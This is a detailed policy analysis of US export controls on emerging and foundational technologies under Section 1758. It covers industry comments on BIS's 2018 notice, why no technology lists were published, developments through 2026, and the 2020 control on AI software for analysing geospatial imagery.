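Engine called the AI category the "most troublesome" part of the notice. Many start-ups had never dealt with export controls, since they made nothing military and used no encryption. A large company can pass a licence application to its lawyers, but a small team would have to spend its own time and money on one and might miss its chance to enter a market. Engine also argued that investors avoid firms whose legal position is unclear, citing a 2014 study it had published with a consultancy.

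The worry became more concrete because BIS's list was linked to CFIUS reviews. Akin Gump explained that, under a pilot programme then in force, a start-up working on a listed technology in certain sectors might have to report a foreign investment 45 days before closing the deal, even if the investor took only a small stake.

The Internet Association observed that a licence requirement often works as a ban, because research and hiring move faster than licensing. It suggested that, in fields the government did not yet understand, BIS could let exports go ahead without a licence but require companies to report them, then use the reports to decide whether a control was necessary.

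Other commenters worried about the whole industry's position abroad. Watney (2019), in comments for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that developers everywhere built AI on American tools such as TensorFlow and Amazon's cloud. He saw this as a form of soft power because the companies behind the tools broadly believed in open collaboration and limits on surveillance. If controls drove developers to rival platforms, he warned, illiberal uses of AI might spread further.

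Watney showed that American companies led the market, but he offered little evidence that the tools carry their makers' values. He cited China's use of machine learning against its Uighur minority, but this happened while American tools were available worldwide. TensorFlow was also open-source software that anyone could download, and BIS generally does not control published material. The argument is stronger for cloud services and paid products. BSA (2019) wanted BIS to exempt commercially available software outright. In FreightWaves' *BIS urged to 'narrowly target' emerging tech*, BSA's policy director also proposed that BIS review the effect on American leadership before listing any technology.

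### The Semiconductor Industry Association's definition

The Semiconductor Industry Association proposed the most carefully worded answer to BIS's first question. It read Section 1758 as covering only "technology" in the export-control sense of know-how, and not goods or software. An emerging technology would then be a specific core technology, still in development, that BIS had shown to be essential to national security. It would also have to meet four conditions, joined by "and":

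- (a) it is "required" for developing specific and identifiable potential weapons, or intelligence or terrorist applications;
- (b) it would give the United States a specific and identifiable qualitative military or intelligence advantage;
- (c) it is not available in foreign countries, and nobody is developing it there;
- (d) no existing multilateral control covers it.

Five exclusions followed. BIS could not list a technology if a unilateral control would harm American research on it, or would fail to stop countries of concern from developing it or getting it elsewhere. It also could not act without fully considering the economic effect, or where allies were unlikely to accept the control. The last exclusion covered know-how for producing things, or for using things already in production.

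Suppose BIS had applied this in January 2019 to computer vision, which it had described as "object recognition, image understanding".

| Part of the definition | Computer vision in January 2019 | Relation to the statute and the notice |
|---|---|---|
| BIS has shown that it is essential to security | BIS had published no such case | "Essential" is in the statute, but the public proof is new |
| (a) Required for a specific weapon or other application | Fails: the same methods find bicycles in a photo collection | Stricter: a potential application was enough in the notice |
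| (b) Would give a specific advantage | Fails for the field, though one system might pass | Stricter: "could" in the notice, and an alternative to (a) |
| (c) Absent abroad | Fails: DJI and Hikvision were selling it | Stricter: the statute makes this a matter to take into account |
| (d) No multilateral control | Passes for the uncontrolled parts that BIS meant | Close to the statute |
| No harm to American research | Fails: laboratories relied on foreign staff | Stricter: the statute makes this a matter to take into account |
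| Control would be effective | Fails: much of the code was open | Stricter: the statute makes this a matter to take into account |
| Economic effect fully considered | BIS could have done this | Follows the Act's general policy |
| Allies likely to accept | Doubtful | Stricter: BIS must propose the control to allies, who may refuse |
| Not production know-how, or know-how for using products already in production | Fails in part: it was in everyday products | No counterpart in Section 1758 |

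Failing one criterion is enough to keep a technology off the list, so the field as a whole could not qualify, which was a sensible result. A much narrower candidate, such as a new method for finding camouflaged missile launchers in satellite photographs, would also have had trouble. The method has a specific intelligence use and might well give an advantage. But any government with reconnaissance satellites has reason to work on the same problem, and under (c) a single foreign project is enough to disqualify the method. A licence rule would also make it harder for the American team to work with foreign colleagues, which counts as harm to research.

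BIS controlled software of roughly this kind a year later. It imposed the control unilaterally and with immediate effect, using the temporary entry numbers introduced in 2012, and took comments afterwards (Akin Gump, *BIS Publishes New 0Y521 Control*, 2020).

The Semiconductor Industry Association said its standards were only a distillation of the Act. Much of the vocabulary does come from the Act, but the association turned factors that officials must weigh into conditions that any technology must meet to be controlled. The Act lets BIS decide that a serious threat justifies some harm to research, while the association's definition would not allow this however serious the threat. The definition was also stricter than Akin Gump's sample, which had kept the word "could" and had no exclusion for production know-how. The association's exclusion of such know-how ran against the Bucy report, which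 had treated manufacturing know-how as the most important thing to protect.

Condition (a) also leaves few technologies to add because, as the association explained, existing rules already control know-how required for developing military items, including items not yet in production. A technology tied closely enough to a weapon to pass (a) would usually be controlled already. The association concluded that the set of technologies still needing control "must, by definition, be very small", which, if right, means Congress had given BIS a minor task.

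The association went further and separately asked BIS to delay every new control until the relevant supplier group had agreed to it. Under Section 1758, the United States imposes a control first and then proposes it abroad. Waiting for agreement would have made the section almost unnecessary, because a technology that allies had already agreed to control could go through the ordinary process.

The association gave better advice on process. It urged BIS to set up a permanent, properly staffed office to screen patents, dissertations, conference papers and other sources for new technologies, and warned that occasional efforts would produce outdated controls. The Pentagon's critical technologies list had become outdated in this way.

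### Commenters who wanted more control

CSIS made the fullest case for stricter rules. Lewis argued that China was a rival unlike the Soviet Union, because its economy was deeply tied to America's and it still depended on Western technology. Cold War officials had set thresholds based on how advanced a technology was and how close the Soviets were to it. Lewis thought this could not work for most emerging technologies, because companies now developed them for ordinary customers and nobody could precisely judge their military use, or sometimes even how they would develop. He compared them to cloth or steel, which armies use but governments do not treat as sensitive goods.

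Hypersonics was an exception because its military purpose was plain and officials could fit it into the existing system. For the rest, Lewis proposed a catch-all, a rule that requires a licence based on who will receive an item and how they will use it. It would apply only to China and include a list of military and security bodies that could not receive the technologies. He proposed starting with a few like-minded countries instead of waiting for Wassenaar, citing an earlier agreement between the United States and Japan on supercomputers.

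Lewis would still have exempted fundamental research, open-source technology and most finished products from controls. For example, he would have reviewed any transfer of designs or know-how from Kuka, a German robot maker that a Chinese company had bought, but allowed sales of Kuka's robots to ordinary factories. He also thought it safe to sell graphics processors to Chinese makers of smart cars.

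A catch-all spares BIS the hardest part of early control, which is defining a technology before anyone understands it, but BIS then has to know the buyer. Lewis acknowledged that the background of Chinese firms is difficult to discern and that a catch-all "may catch too much". The Internet Association opposed catch-all categories as confusing, but Microsoft, BSA's policy director and the Semiconductor Industry Association all recommended controls on particular users and uses where a technical entry would be too broad. On this point the strictest commenter and much of the industry were fairly close. They still disagreed about how many users to name and whether to exempt commercial products.

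Their preference fit poorly with the statute, which told BIS to identify technologies. IBM came closer to what Congress had asked for. According to Schwarber, the company had advocated new controls on a "narrow list" of emerging technologies, but considered many of the categories old and available worldwide. It wanted BIS to follow a "do no harm principle" in young fields such as quantum computing.

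### CSET's ranking of control points in AI

Matheny asked which parts of AI, one of the fourteen categories, a government could control. He judged AI software a poor target, AI chips an undesirable one for the time being, and chipmaking equipment a good one.

Matheny thought software was generally a poor target for controls, partly because people can copy and steal it easily. It was also hard to define. The software side of AI consists of principles, algorithms, architectures, datasets and parameter weights (the numbers that a model learns in training), and he thought it impractical to list them all in a rule. A vague entry would lead careful researchers to share less than the law allowed and give reckless ones a way to avoid complying. He made exceptions for products designed for police and intelligence agencies, components of censorship tools, and biometric technology that could serve mass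 surveillance. He thought controls on these might even improve the government's relations with AI researchers.

He objected that chip controls would push other countries to make their own chips. He cited the American decision to stop Intel from supplying processors for Chinese supercomputers. China fitted its Sunway TaihuLight machine with locally designed processors, and within a year and a half it was the fastest computer in the world. The example is not conclusive, because designing a processor usually takes longer than that, so Chinese engineers had probably started before the American decision.

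Chipmaking equipment was different because few firms could build it. Matheny put the American share of world production at 47 per cent, Japan's at 30 and the Netherlands' at more than 17. Lithography equipment prints circuit patterns onto silicon, and one set of the newest cost $120 million. Such tools are too large and fragile to smuggle easily. Officials could define and track them, and existing controls had not led other countries to produce substitutes.

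In October 2022 the US government restricted exports of both the most advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. This went against Matheny's advice on chips but followed it on equipment. As he predicted, Huawei and other Chinese companies now sell AI chips in place of American ones. They make far fewer than Nvidia, the leading American supplier, in large part because they cannot buy the best equipment, which supports his advice to control equipment. His remark about substitutes has held up less well, since Chinese equipment makers have grown quickly under the tighter controls.

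The verdict on software is harder to check. Chinese laboratories now publish strong AI models that anyone can download. But BIS had no broad control on AI software while those laboratories were catching up, so their success does not show whether such a control would have slowed them.

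## The lists that were never published, and the dispute over why

After the comment period on emerging technologies closed in January 2019, BIS published no list of them. It waited until August 2020, two years after Congress passed the Act, to ask the public about foundational technologies, which Section 1758 also required it to control.

### The notice on foundational technologies

BIS's *Identification and Review of Controls for Certain Foundational Technologies* (2020) was again a request for information, not a proposed rule. This time BIS gave no numbered examples. It mentioned chipmaking equipment and related software, lasers, sensors and underwater systems, and said many such items could be tied to military innovation in China, Russia or Venezuela. It did not name a specific product or process in any of these fields.

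BIS planned to search among items it already regulated lightly. Some have an entry on the control list but need a licence for only a few destinations, under anti-terrorism controls. Others have no entry, and BIS labels these EAR99. An American company can usually ship either kind to China without a licence. If BIS found that Chinese arms makers relied on an ordinary industrial laser, for example, it could write a new entry requiring a licence for China.

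One suggestion was to look for items that foreign buyers had tried to obtain illegally, because the attempts might show that a foreign military programme depended on American technology. Officials can find this evidence in their own case files, but only for items that some buyers already cannot get legally.

BIS defined foundational technologies much more loosely, as those that "may warrant stricter controls" if a present or potential use posed a threat to national security. The definition did not require that other important technologies depend on them, which is what "foundational" usually means. Almost any laser or sensor has a potential military use, so the definition excluded very little.

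BIS did settle one question left over from 2018, stating that foundational technologies would include goods and software as well as know-how. The Semiconductor Industry Association had read Section 1758 as covering only know-how. BIS also asked whether controls on particular users and uses could replace or supplement controls on technologies, an idea that both industry and the strictest commenter had favoured.

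Rafaelof (2021), in *Unfinished Business*, counted 54 comments on the notice, compared with 246 on the 2018 notice. Companies that could not tell whether the notice concerned their products probably had less reason to comment. By June 2021, BIS had published nothing further.

Foundational technologies fall in the later stage of Collingridge's dilemma, when a technology is already established. Controls on them take away existing sales, whereas controls on emerging technologies mostly take away sales that companies hope to make.

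### The Commission study of 2021

Rafaelof was a policy analyst at the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to report on how trade with China affects national security. Her staff study checked ten requirements of the Export Control Reform Act and the investment law that Congress passed with it. The government had met eight, mostly by writing reports, setting up procedures and issuing regulations, but had not finished the lists of emerging and foundational technologies. She concluded that the Commerce Department had "failed to carry out its responsibilities".

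Section 1758 does not require a separate published list, although Rafaelof treated the lists as a legal requirement. BIS could comply by adding one entry at a time to the control list. Her complaint about method is stronger, because three years after the Act, neither companies nor other agencies knew how BIS decided whether a technology qualified.

She also found that BIS had made little use of the advisory committee that was supposed to look five to ten years ahead. BIS gave an existing committee this task in 2018 and began recruiting members that August. The committee, with 19 members from industry and universities, first met in its new role in May 2020. It met twice more in the following year, apparently with lively discussion, but Rafaelof found no conclusions or follow-up. BIS could have commissioned a report from it on particular technologies but had not. The committee still exists,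 and PolicyRisk's *Closed-Door Talks on Exporting Cutting-Edge Tech* (2026) summarised an official notice of a meeting on 2 June 2026, most of it closed to the public. Members may need to discuss secret information, but closed sessions also prevent outsiders from judging whether the committee's advice has any effect.

The missing lists mattered most to CFIUS. Its pilot programme for reporting investments in critical technologies ran from October 2018 to February 2020, covered 27 industries and captured 114 transactions. In October 2020 the Treasury dropped the list of industries and tied the reporting duty to the export control lists. After that, even a highly sensitive technology did not trigger the reporting duty until BIS had listed it.

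Rafaelof tried to show how much CFIUS might be missing by citing research from Georgetown's CSET, which found that American AI start-ups attracted just over $17 billion of disclosed foreign investment in 2019 and 2020. That total is a poor measure of the gap because it includes investors from every country, and BIS would have listed only particular AI technologies. A finished list would have covered an unknown fraction of the deals. Rafaelof claimed only that it would probably have covered some.

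CFIUS can also review a deal that nobody has reported. In May 2020 it stopped Ekso Bionics, a Californian maker of robotic suits for medical and industrial use, from entering a joint venture with Chinese investors. American agencies were concerned that the suits might have military applications. BIS had named robotics as a category in 2018 but had listed no technologies in it. CFIUS could block the deal without the list, but it had to learn of the deal by other means. The missing list does harm when CFIUS never hears of a deal, and nobody has counted such deals.

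Companies had the opposite worry, that a technology they were already selling or raising money for might appear on a later list. Rafaelof thought the uncertainty was making foreign investors wary. She noted that foreign direct investment in the United States fell by 37.7 per cent in 2019, but conceded that this uncertainty was only one of many influences and that investment was falling worldwide.

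### One name in place of two

In May 2022, in a proposal to control four marine toxins, BIS announced that it would no longer try to sort technologies into emerging and foundational and would call both "Section 1758 technologies". According to *BIS Looks to Ease Path to Export Controls on Critical Technologies*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS expected the change to make other agencies' reviews more efficient and bring controls into force sooner. It added that CFIUS screening would not change, because the investment law treats both kinds as critical.

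The distinction between emerging and foundational technologies, which officials argued over, had never had legal consequences. The statute sets the same conditions for both and leads to the same controls. BIS had nevertheless issued two separate notices, 21 months apart, on the assumption that the two kinds needed separate definitions.

After dropping the words, BIS still had to make the harder judgement of whether a technology was essential to national security. It no longer had two categories to fill, so nobody could now expect two lists. From 2022 the practical question was how many individual controls BIS would issue under the section.

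### The rule of June 2026

On 4 June 2026 the White House budget office, which reviews important rules before agencies publish them, received a BIS rule called "Critical Technologies Controls". Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends Critical Technologies Controls IFR to OMB* (2026) reported that BIS had submitted it as an interim final rule, which takes effect before public comment. The official description mentions only changes "based on Section 1758 technology controls", and the blog found the rule's scope too vague to assess. It listed some fields that might be relevant, including biotechnology and quantum information, but took them from a 2024 White House list of critical and emerging technologies.

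The Commerce Department's agenda of forthcoming rules did not settle the matter. In July 2026 it listed controls on "certain critical technologies" for the following twelve months, but as a proposed rule, which would have no effect until BIS considered comments and issued a final version. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket* also shows that the department had withdrawn two related plans, a rule on emerging technologies that could threaten national security or foreign policy and a proposal on brain-computer interfaces. BIS may have folded their contents into the critical technologies rule, but the agenda does not mark them as merged, as it does for a different withdrawn rule.

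By late October the rule had disappeared from the budget office's list of pending reviews, *Executive Order Review Search Results*, so the review had ended. The office may have approved the rule or BIS may have withdrawn it, but the list does not record which. BIS does not appear to have published the rule by early December 2026. Its home page, *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*, then gave most prominence to a November rule on remote access to AI chips and did not mention critical technologies, though this is weak evidence because an agency does not feature every rule on its home page.

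Meanwhile the department had found a way to use Section 1758 without listing any technology. In June 2026 it restricted exports of two AI models by letter, citing the section's power to impose interim controls as one of its two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). A letter binds only the company that receives it, here Anthropic, and other developers learn little from it about which of their models might qualify.

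### Reluctance to restrict exporters

Nazak Nikakhtar, a senior Commerce Department official in the first Trump administration, and other critics blame the department itself. They think it lacked the will to impose controls or favored the exporters it was supposed to regulate. Their suspicion is reasonable because the department is also responsible for promoting American exports.

Rafaelof's count seems to support the view that the department was unwilling to publish the lists, because the department completed the reports and procedures but not the two tasks that would have cost companies sales. But those two tasks were also by far the most difficult, and a willing agency might have left them unfinished too.

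BIS's actions elsewhere are a better test of whether it simply served exporters, and they show that it did not. Its October 2022 controls on chips and chipmaking equipment covered important products of some of the largest American technology companies. It has also punished exporters heavily. In February 2026 Applied Materials and its Korean subsidiary agreed to pay about $252 million over unlicensed shipments of chipmaking equipment, the second-largest penalty in the bureau's history, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

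Political will above the bureau still matters. The chip controls followed from a political decision about what to deny China. Nobody made a comparable decision about most of the fourteen fields in the 2018 notice, so for those fields officials had to find both the technology and the reason to control it. More recently, political pressure has sometimes worked against controls. Miller & Chevalier describe a growing use of export controls as a tool of foreign policy, and the administration has suspended one important control during trade negotiations with China.

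### Whether there was much to list

Kevin Wolf, who had urged Congress to choose narrow controls, offered a different explanation in *A Null Set?*. He argued that Congress had asked for something hard to find and that a short list may be the right answer. The Semiconductor Industry Association had made much the same argument in its comments on the 2018 notice.

The argument rests on how much the statute's conditions rule out. Existing controls already cover most know-how with an obvious military purpose, and much of the rest is either useful to armies but not essential or already sold by foreign companies.

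BIS's later record partly supports Wolf. The agency did find technologies to control, from chip-design software to quantum computers, but these controls are few and mostly narrow, as he would have expected. They do not show how many candidates BIS missed, because the public record would look the same whether the agency searched hard and found little or barely searched.

BIS could have removed that doubt by explaining its results. For example, it might have reported that it had examined speech recognition and found that foreign companies sold equivalent products, or that no use of it was essential to security. It could have left secret evidence out of such a report and still told companies and CFIUS which fields they could stop worrying about. Rafaelof thought that even a clear method, without the finished lists, would help them. A short list is a defensible answer to Congress, but BIS never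 published its reasoning, so others could not check it.

### Too few specialists

Identifying technologies requires people who understand both the science and its military uses. In its budget request for 2021, BIS asked for five more positions to work on emerging and foundational technologies, citing the need for technical skills. Five people would have been a small addition for work that covered fourteen fields, from hypersonics to biotechnology, each with its own specialist literature.

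The shortage has probably grown worse. Timura and Toussaint (2026), in *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up*, report that BIS, an agency of 500 people, lost a series of long-serving officials in the first year of the second Trump administration and issued new regulations more slowly. Miller & Chevalier also report high staff turnover and a long government shutdown. But these departures cannot explain why BIS published no list between 2018 and 2024, when many of its experienced officials were still there.

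During those years BIS also wrote long, technically demanding rules on chips and chipmaking equipment and revised them several times. It therefore had some of the necessary expertise and used it on chips. If specialists were scarce, that choice left fewer of them to search for new technologies in other fields.

The money Congress has since added may not change this. BIS received $44 million more for 2026, for enforcement and the protection of sensitive technologies, and it hired mainly agents and officers posted abroad. For 2027 it has requested a further $215 million, which would more than double the enforcement team and give it specialised engineers. Those engineers would help prove that a company broke an existing rule, which is different work from finding technologies that need a new one.

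### Disagreement between agencies

The departments that jointly identify technologies do not publish their discussions, so it is hard to know how often they disagreed. The most direct evidence that the joint process was slow is BIS's explanation of the 2022 change. The agency expected faster review after dropping the two labels, which implies that the labels had been taking up reviewers' time.

Rafaelof could not establish how other agencies contributed to the lists, but she showed that they were reaching conclusions separately. In September 2020 the State Department advised companies on how to avoid selling surveillance products to governments that abuse human rights. BIS had named face and voice recognition in its 2018 notice and asked the public about advanced surveillance systems in July 2020. By June 2021 it had still not controlled the newer kinds of surveillance software, although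 the government had already restricted sales to several companies that make such systems.

These events suggest poor coordination more than open dispute. Disagreement would be harder to see from outside, because an agency can delay a draft rule it objects to without publishing anything. It therefore remains a plausible explanation for the delay, though there is less public evidence for it than for the others.

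### Listing companies instead

Several of those surveillance companies are on the Entity List, a list of foreign companies, institutes and people that can't be sent some or all items under BIS's rules without a licence. BIS can add a company because of what it does, without defining any technology. Huawei and Hikvision are on the list. The government used it more and more in the years when BIS was supposed to be identifying technologies, and Rafaelof saw it as the approach officials had come to favour.

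To control a new kind of sensor, BIS has to describe it precisely enough for exporters to recognise it, consider whether foreign firms make it, and accept that harmless customers will need licences too. BIS only has to name a Chinese missile laboratory to stop it from buying the sensor directly, but the laboratory can still buy through a company that BIS has not named, or get the know-how through an ordinary customer. Rafaelof concluded that company listings work well against specific bad actors, while technology controls deal better with wider risks.

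In September 2025 BIS tried to close part of this gap with a rule that applied the restrictions to any company at least 50 per cent owned by listed companies. Within two months it suspended the rule for a year because of trade negotiations with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. During the suspension, an unlisted subsidiary can buy many items that its parent cannot.

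The Entity List probably reduced the pressure to define technologies while BIS was adding to it quickly, but it explains less about recent years. By Miller & Chevalier's count, BIS added 143 entities in 2025, the last of them in October, and none in the first half of 2026. BIS had slowed its controls on both companies and technologies, so it was not simply replacing one with the other. Staff losses and the negotiations with China fit that pattern better.

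### Giving the task to someone else

Some critics concluded that BIS should not do this work alone, or at all. Rafaelof asked Congress to consider whether the Commerce Department was best placed to enforce export controls and, if not, who should have the authority. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body Congress had set up, and Emily Kilcrease of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, each proposed moving at least part of the work of identifying the technologies elsewhere.

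How much this would help depends on which explanation for the delay is right. If the Commerce Department favours exporters, an agency without an export-promotion role should act faster. If the problem is a lack of expertise, the work should go to people who already have it, such as those in government laboratories. If Wolf is right that few technologies qualify, a new body would find the same small number, but might feel obliged to list more to justify its existence.

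The Defense Department had earlier let its own list go out of date, even though it had military expertise and no duty to promote exports. The White House has published a list of critical and emerging technologies, which includes fields as broad as "biotechnologies" and "human-machine interfaces". Publishing such a list is much easier than what Congress asked of BIS, because the White House list does not require exporters to get licences.

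In one recent case, other parts of the government did take over the drafting. BIS published its rule on remote access to AI chips in November 2026, but stated in the accompanying press release that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (BIS 2026). The rule covered chips the government had already decided to control, so the drafters did not have to identify a new technology. Still, the case shows that the White House can move the drafting of a control out of BIS without waiting for Congress to change the law.

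## Software that analyses satellite images, 2020

From 6 January 2020, a year after comments on its 2018 notice closed, BIS required a licence to export certain AI programs that learn to find objects in satellite and aerial pictures. Akin Gump's *BIS Publishes a Temporary Unilateral Control* (2020), which Kevin Wolf co-wrote, called this the first dual-use control explicitly for a kind of AI software. BIS listed the software under 0D521, one of its temporary classification numbers.

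### The four features

The entry applied to software for "geospatial imagery", a phrase that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not define but that roughly means pictures tied to places on the earth's surface. A program fell under the entry if its makers had "specially designed" it for training a deep convolutional neural network to analyse such pictures and point clouds, and if it had all four features listed in BIS's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020). A point cloud is a set of measured points in space, such as a laser scanner produces.

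The program must have a graphical interface in which the analyst can pick out examples. For example, the analyst marks trucks in a few photographs, and the program cuts out those pieces as positive samples. Pieces without a truck, such as those showing sheds or stretches of road, are the negative samples. A tool that only reads a folder of already labelled pictures lacks this feature.

The software must also normalise the positive samples, removing irrelevant differences by resizing the trucks to one scale, evening out their colours and rotating them to point the same way. Rotation matters more in pictures taken from above, where a truck can point in any direction, than in street photographs, where its wheels are nearly always at the bottom. But developers often add rotated copies of the samples instead, so that the network learns to recognise a truck at any angle. Software built this way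 does not normalise rotation, so the entry does not cover it.

Next, the program must train the network on the samples. A convolutional network passes small filters over a picture in many layers. The early layers respond to edges and the later ones to shapes made of edges. During training, the program adjusts the filters until the network can tell trucks from everything else. A finished truck detector that the buyer cannot train lacks this feature, although a foreign army might find it just as useful.

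Finally, the program must use the trained network to find trucks in new pictures by matching the trucks' "rotational pattern" with that of the samples. BIS did not define this phrase either. A program that trains a network but relies on other software to search the pictures lacks this feature.

A product falls outside the control if it lacks any one of the four features, and a developer could probably drop the normalising step and still sell a program that did the same job. Cooley's *Commerce Zooms in on AI Software for Geospatial Imagery Analysis* (2020) warned that "specially designed" is a broad term in the export rules and can sometimes cover software that is merely capable of use with such networks. The control's scope therefore depends mostly on the four features.

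Entry 0D521 did not cover know-how, so an American engineer did not need a licence under it to explain to a foreign colleague how to build the program. The Bucy report of 1976 had recommended that export controls focus primarily on know-how rather than products.

### A present-day vision model

General vision models can now find objects from a written description. If an analyst types "military trucks", the model outlines the trucks in the picture. Its developer has already trained it on a very large collection of pictures of all kinds.

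| What the 2020 entry required | A general vision model |
|---|---|
| Specially designed for training a network to analyse geospatial imagery | No. Its purpose is finding objects in any picture, and its training is over |
| An interface for picking out samples | No. The analyst types a description |
| Normalises the positive samples | No. The analyst supplies no samples |
| Trains a deep convolutional network on them | No. Many of these models also use another kind of network, the transformer |
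| Finds objects by matching rotational patterns | Probably not, though the phrase is unclear |

The entry does not cover the model. A harder case is a satellite-image product built around the model, with a screen where customers label their own examples of trucks and retrain it. The product has the interface and training functions the entry describes, and it finds trucks in new images. The entry would still not cover it if it used a transformer or did not rotate the samples to face the same way.

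BIS defined the software by the steps it performed, and developers have since found ways to do the task without most of them. The definition of intrusion software, by contrast, was too broad because it also covered defenders' tools.

### Who needed a licence

The licence requirement applied to every destination except Canada, including close allies such as Britain and Australia. The only other exemption was for exports by or to US government agencies. BIS and the other agencies would decide applications case by case, considering the buyer and the intended use.

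The rule also affected staff inside the United States. According to Akin Gump, a company now needed a licence to show the program's source code, the form that programmers read and edit, to a foreign employee who was neither Canadian nor a permanent resident, even if that employee had written the program. The Semiconductor Industry Association had feared this in 2019. Employees could use the finished program without a licence.

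James Lewis of CSIS thought the target was China. "They want to keep American companies from helping the Chinese make better AI products," he said in a report carried by The Japan Times (2020). BIS did not follow his earlier advice to aim controls only at Chinese users. Its entry applied almost everywhere, so a company selling to a Norwegian mapping agency needed a licence too.

### How lawyers and industry received it

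Many lawyers were relieved. Export Compliance Daily's *Recently Released Export Control Signals BIS Intent to Narrowly Control Emerging Tech* (2020) quoted the law firm Paul Hastings, which expected a "targeted and restrained approach" to other technologies. Another firm, Ropes & Gray, thought fears of sweeping controls might have been unfounded. It expected BIS to issue similar rules within months and warned companies that foreign investments in makers of such software might now have to be submitted to CFIUS.

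Companies in the field were much less pleased. Export Compliance Daily's *Commerce's Export Control on AI Software Causing Confusion, Industry Says* (2020) quoted Sanjay Kumar, head of the World Geospatial Industry Council, who compared supplying the software without AI to supplying "a human body without blood". He exaggerated, since the rule covered only programs with all four features and companies could still apply for licences. Ken Montgomery of the Computing Technology Industry Association said that industry, universities and governments worldwide could build such software, so customers would buy it elsewhere. The Internet Association (2020) told BIS that the rule covered widely available machine learning with no connection to national security.

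The complaint about undefined words had more merit. Akin Gump asked whether "geospatial" included laser scanners on cars, security cameras on rooftops, or a panoramic phone video with location data. *Export Control on Artificial Intelligence Software May Have Unintended Consequences*, from the international optics society SPIE, warned that the rule might cover the software that self-driving cars use to map roads. A car maker's in-house program for labelling road images and training on them could plausibly have all four features, and sending it to the company's engineers in Munich would be an export.

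SPIE's concern about RotEqNet and H-Nets, two published network designs that handle rotation, was less well founded. A network design has no interface for marking samples, so it could not meet the definition by itself.

Jennifer O'Bryan, who wrote SPIE's article, also chaired the committee that advises the Commerce Department on sensors. She told Export Compliance Daily that several terms "desperately need some sort of definition". If the committee's chair could not tell what the terms covered, BIS had probably not checked them with its own advisers. BIS accepted comments for 60 days, but only after the rule was in force. It then renewed the entry twice without changing the wording.

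Barbara Ryan, an adviser to the geospatial council, thought the wording was so specific that it must have had a hidden target. "Who do they want to target?" she asked. According to Akin Gump, officials usually find candidates for the temporary numbers when a company asks the government how to classify a product that no existing entry fits. The wording may have come from such a request, since the four features read like a description of one product, but BIS has not confirmed that it started from one.

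### Whether it was a Section 1758 control

BIS did not mention Section 1758 in the January 2020 rule. It relied on the Export Control Reform Act in general and on the looser test for temporary numbers. It did not explain which part of that test the software met or what danger it saw.

Lawyers disagreed about whether the rule was part of the emerging-technology programme Congress had ordered. White & Case's *Bureau of Industry and Security Issues First “Emerging Technology” Control* (2020) treated it as the start of that programme. Akin Gump said it was not part of it, and its lawyers suspected that officials wanted to act at once and believed Section 1758 would have required them to publish a proposal first. That may be right, although the section also allows interim controls. Rafaelof noted in 2021 that BIS had never said the rule belonged to its work on emerging technologies.

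The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later came closer to claiming that the control fell under Section 1758. Its *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022), which renewed the control, called the software "an emerging technology" and described the bureau's actions as "consistent with" Section 1758, which is not quite the same as acting under it.

The agency's own count is better evidence. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2022*, BIS had controlled 42 technologies under Section 1758 by the end of September 2022, 41 of them multilaterally and one unilaterally. BIS did not name the unilateral one, but it was probably the satellite software. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Planning New Emerging Tech Proposals, Still Reviewing Surveillance Controls* (2021) had put the total at 37 in January 2021, and the five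 new multilateral controls that BIS reported for fiscal 2022, which began in October 2021, bring it to 42. BIS also reported one rule on a unilateral control that year. If BIS added nothing between January and October 2021 and counted the same way throughout, that rule must have concerned a technology it already controlled, which fits the January 2022 renewal of the control on the satellite software.

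The choice between a Section 1758 control and a temporary classification number made little difference to investors, because the investment law also treats items controlled for "regional stability", the reason BIS gave here, as critical technologies. It mattered more for how long the control would last, since a Section 1758 control has no end date but a temporary number expires unless BIS renews it.

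### Two renewals and a lapse

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may renew a temporary control twice, for a year each time, if the government has proposed the control to the relevant supplier group. The United States sent its proposal to the Wassenaar Arrangement in 2020, but the group cancelled its annual meeting that year because of the pandemic. In January 2021, BIS extended the control for a year (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2021). In January 2022 it extended the control again, to 6 January 2023, explaining that the members' limited talks in 2021 had left too little time to discuss the proposal.

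Lack of time is only part of the explanation, because in fiscal 2022 the same members agreed to control chip-design software and new semiconductor materials. They may have thought those controls more urgent, or doubted that image-analysis software could be controlled. SPIE had pointed to evidence that countries outside Wassenaar were already making programs that might exceed the limits in the American entry. Wassenaar's discussions are confidential, and BIS has given no sign that the members ever adopted the control.

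To keep the control beyond three years, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had to determine that an extension served national security or foreign policy, and BIS had to publish the decision. It does not appear to have done so. The January 2025 version of the table of temporary controls on the BIS website, *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, gave 6 January 2023 as the end date. A copy on CustomsMobile, a website that reprints trade regulations, gave the same date in June 2026.

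Under the 2020 rule, the software therefore became EAR99 in January 2023, and exporters can send it to most countries without a licence. BIS seems never to have announced this, and the full entry is still in the regulations. The entry beside it covers an epoxy that hides components from X-ray inspection, and its end date passed in November 2016. An exporter has to notice the dates to learn that the controls have lapsed. In an undated notice, *Issuance of Export Control Regulations*, Berkeley Lab in California asks its staff to report any software that fits the description, but the notice does not mention an end date.

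The Cambridge researchers had recommended in 2019 that every early control carry an expiry date, and here that spared BIS from having to repeal an entry that had quickly become outdated. But BIS did not explain the lapse, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials judged the software harmless, found it too common abroad to control, or missed the deadline.

### Evidence of an effect

No figures for licences under 0D521 appear to be public, and no penalty for breaking the rule is known. BIS's annual report breaks down many licensing figures by supplier group, such as the 24,610 approvals for Wassenaar items in fiscal 2022, but no supplier group had adopted this control.

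The control probably did little to slow other countries' work on analysing satellite images. It did not cover the know-how or the finished detectors, and a foreign developer could build a similar program from published methods. If BIS wrote it with one company's product in mind, though, the control may have been meant to stop a particular sale, and it could have done so without any public record.

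## Biotechnology tools, toxins and brain-computer interfaces

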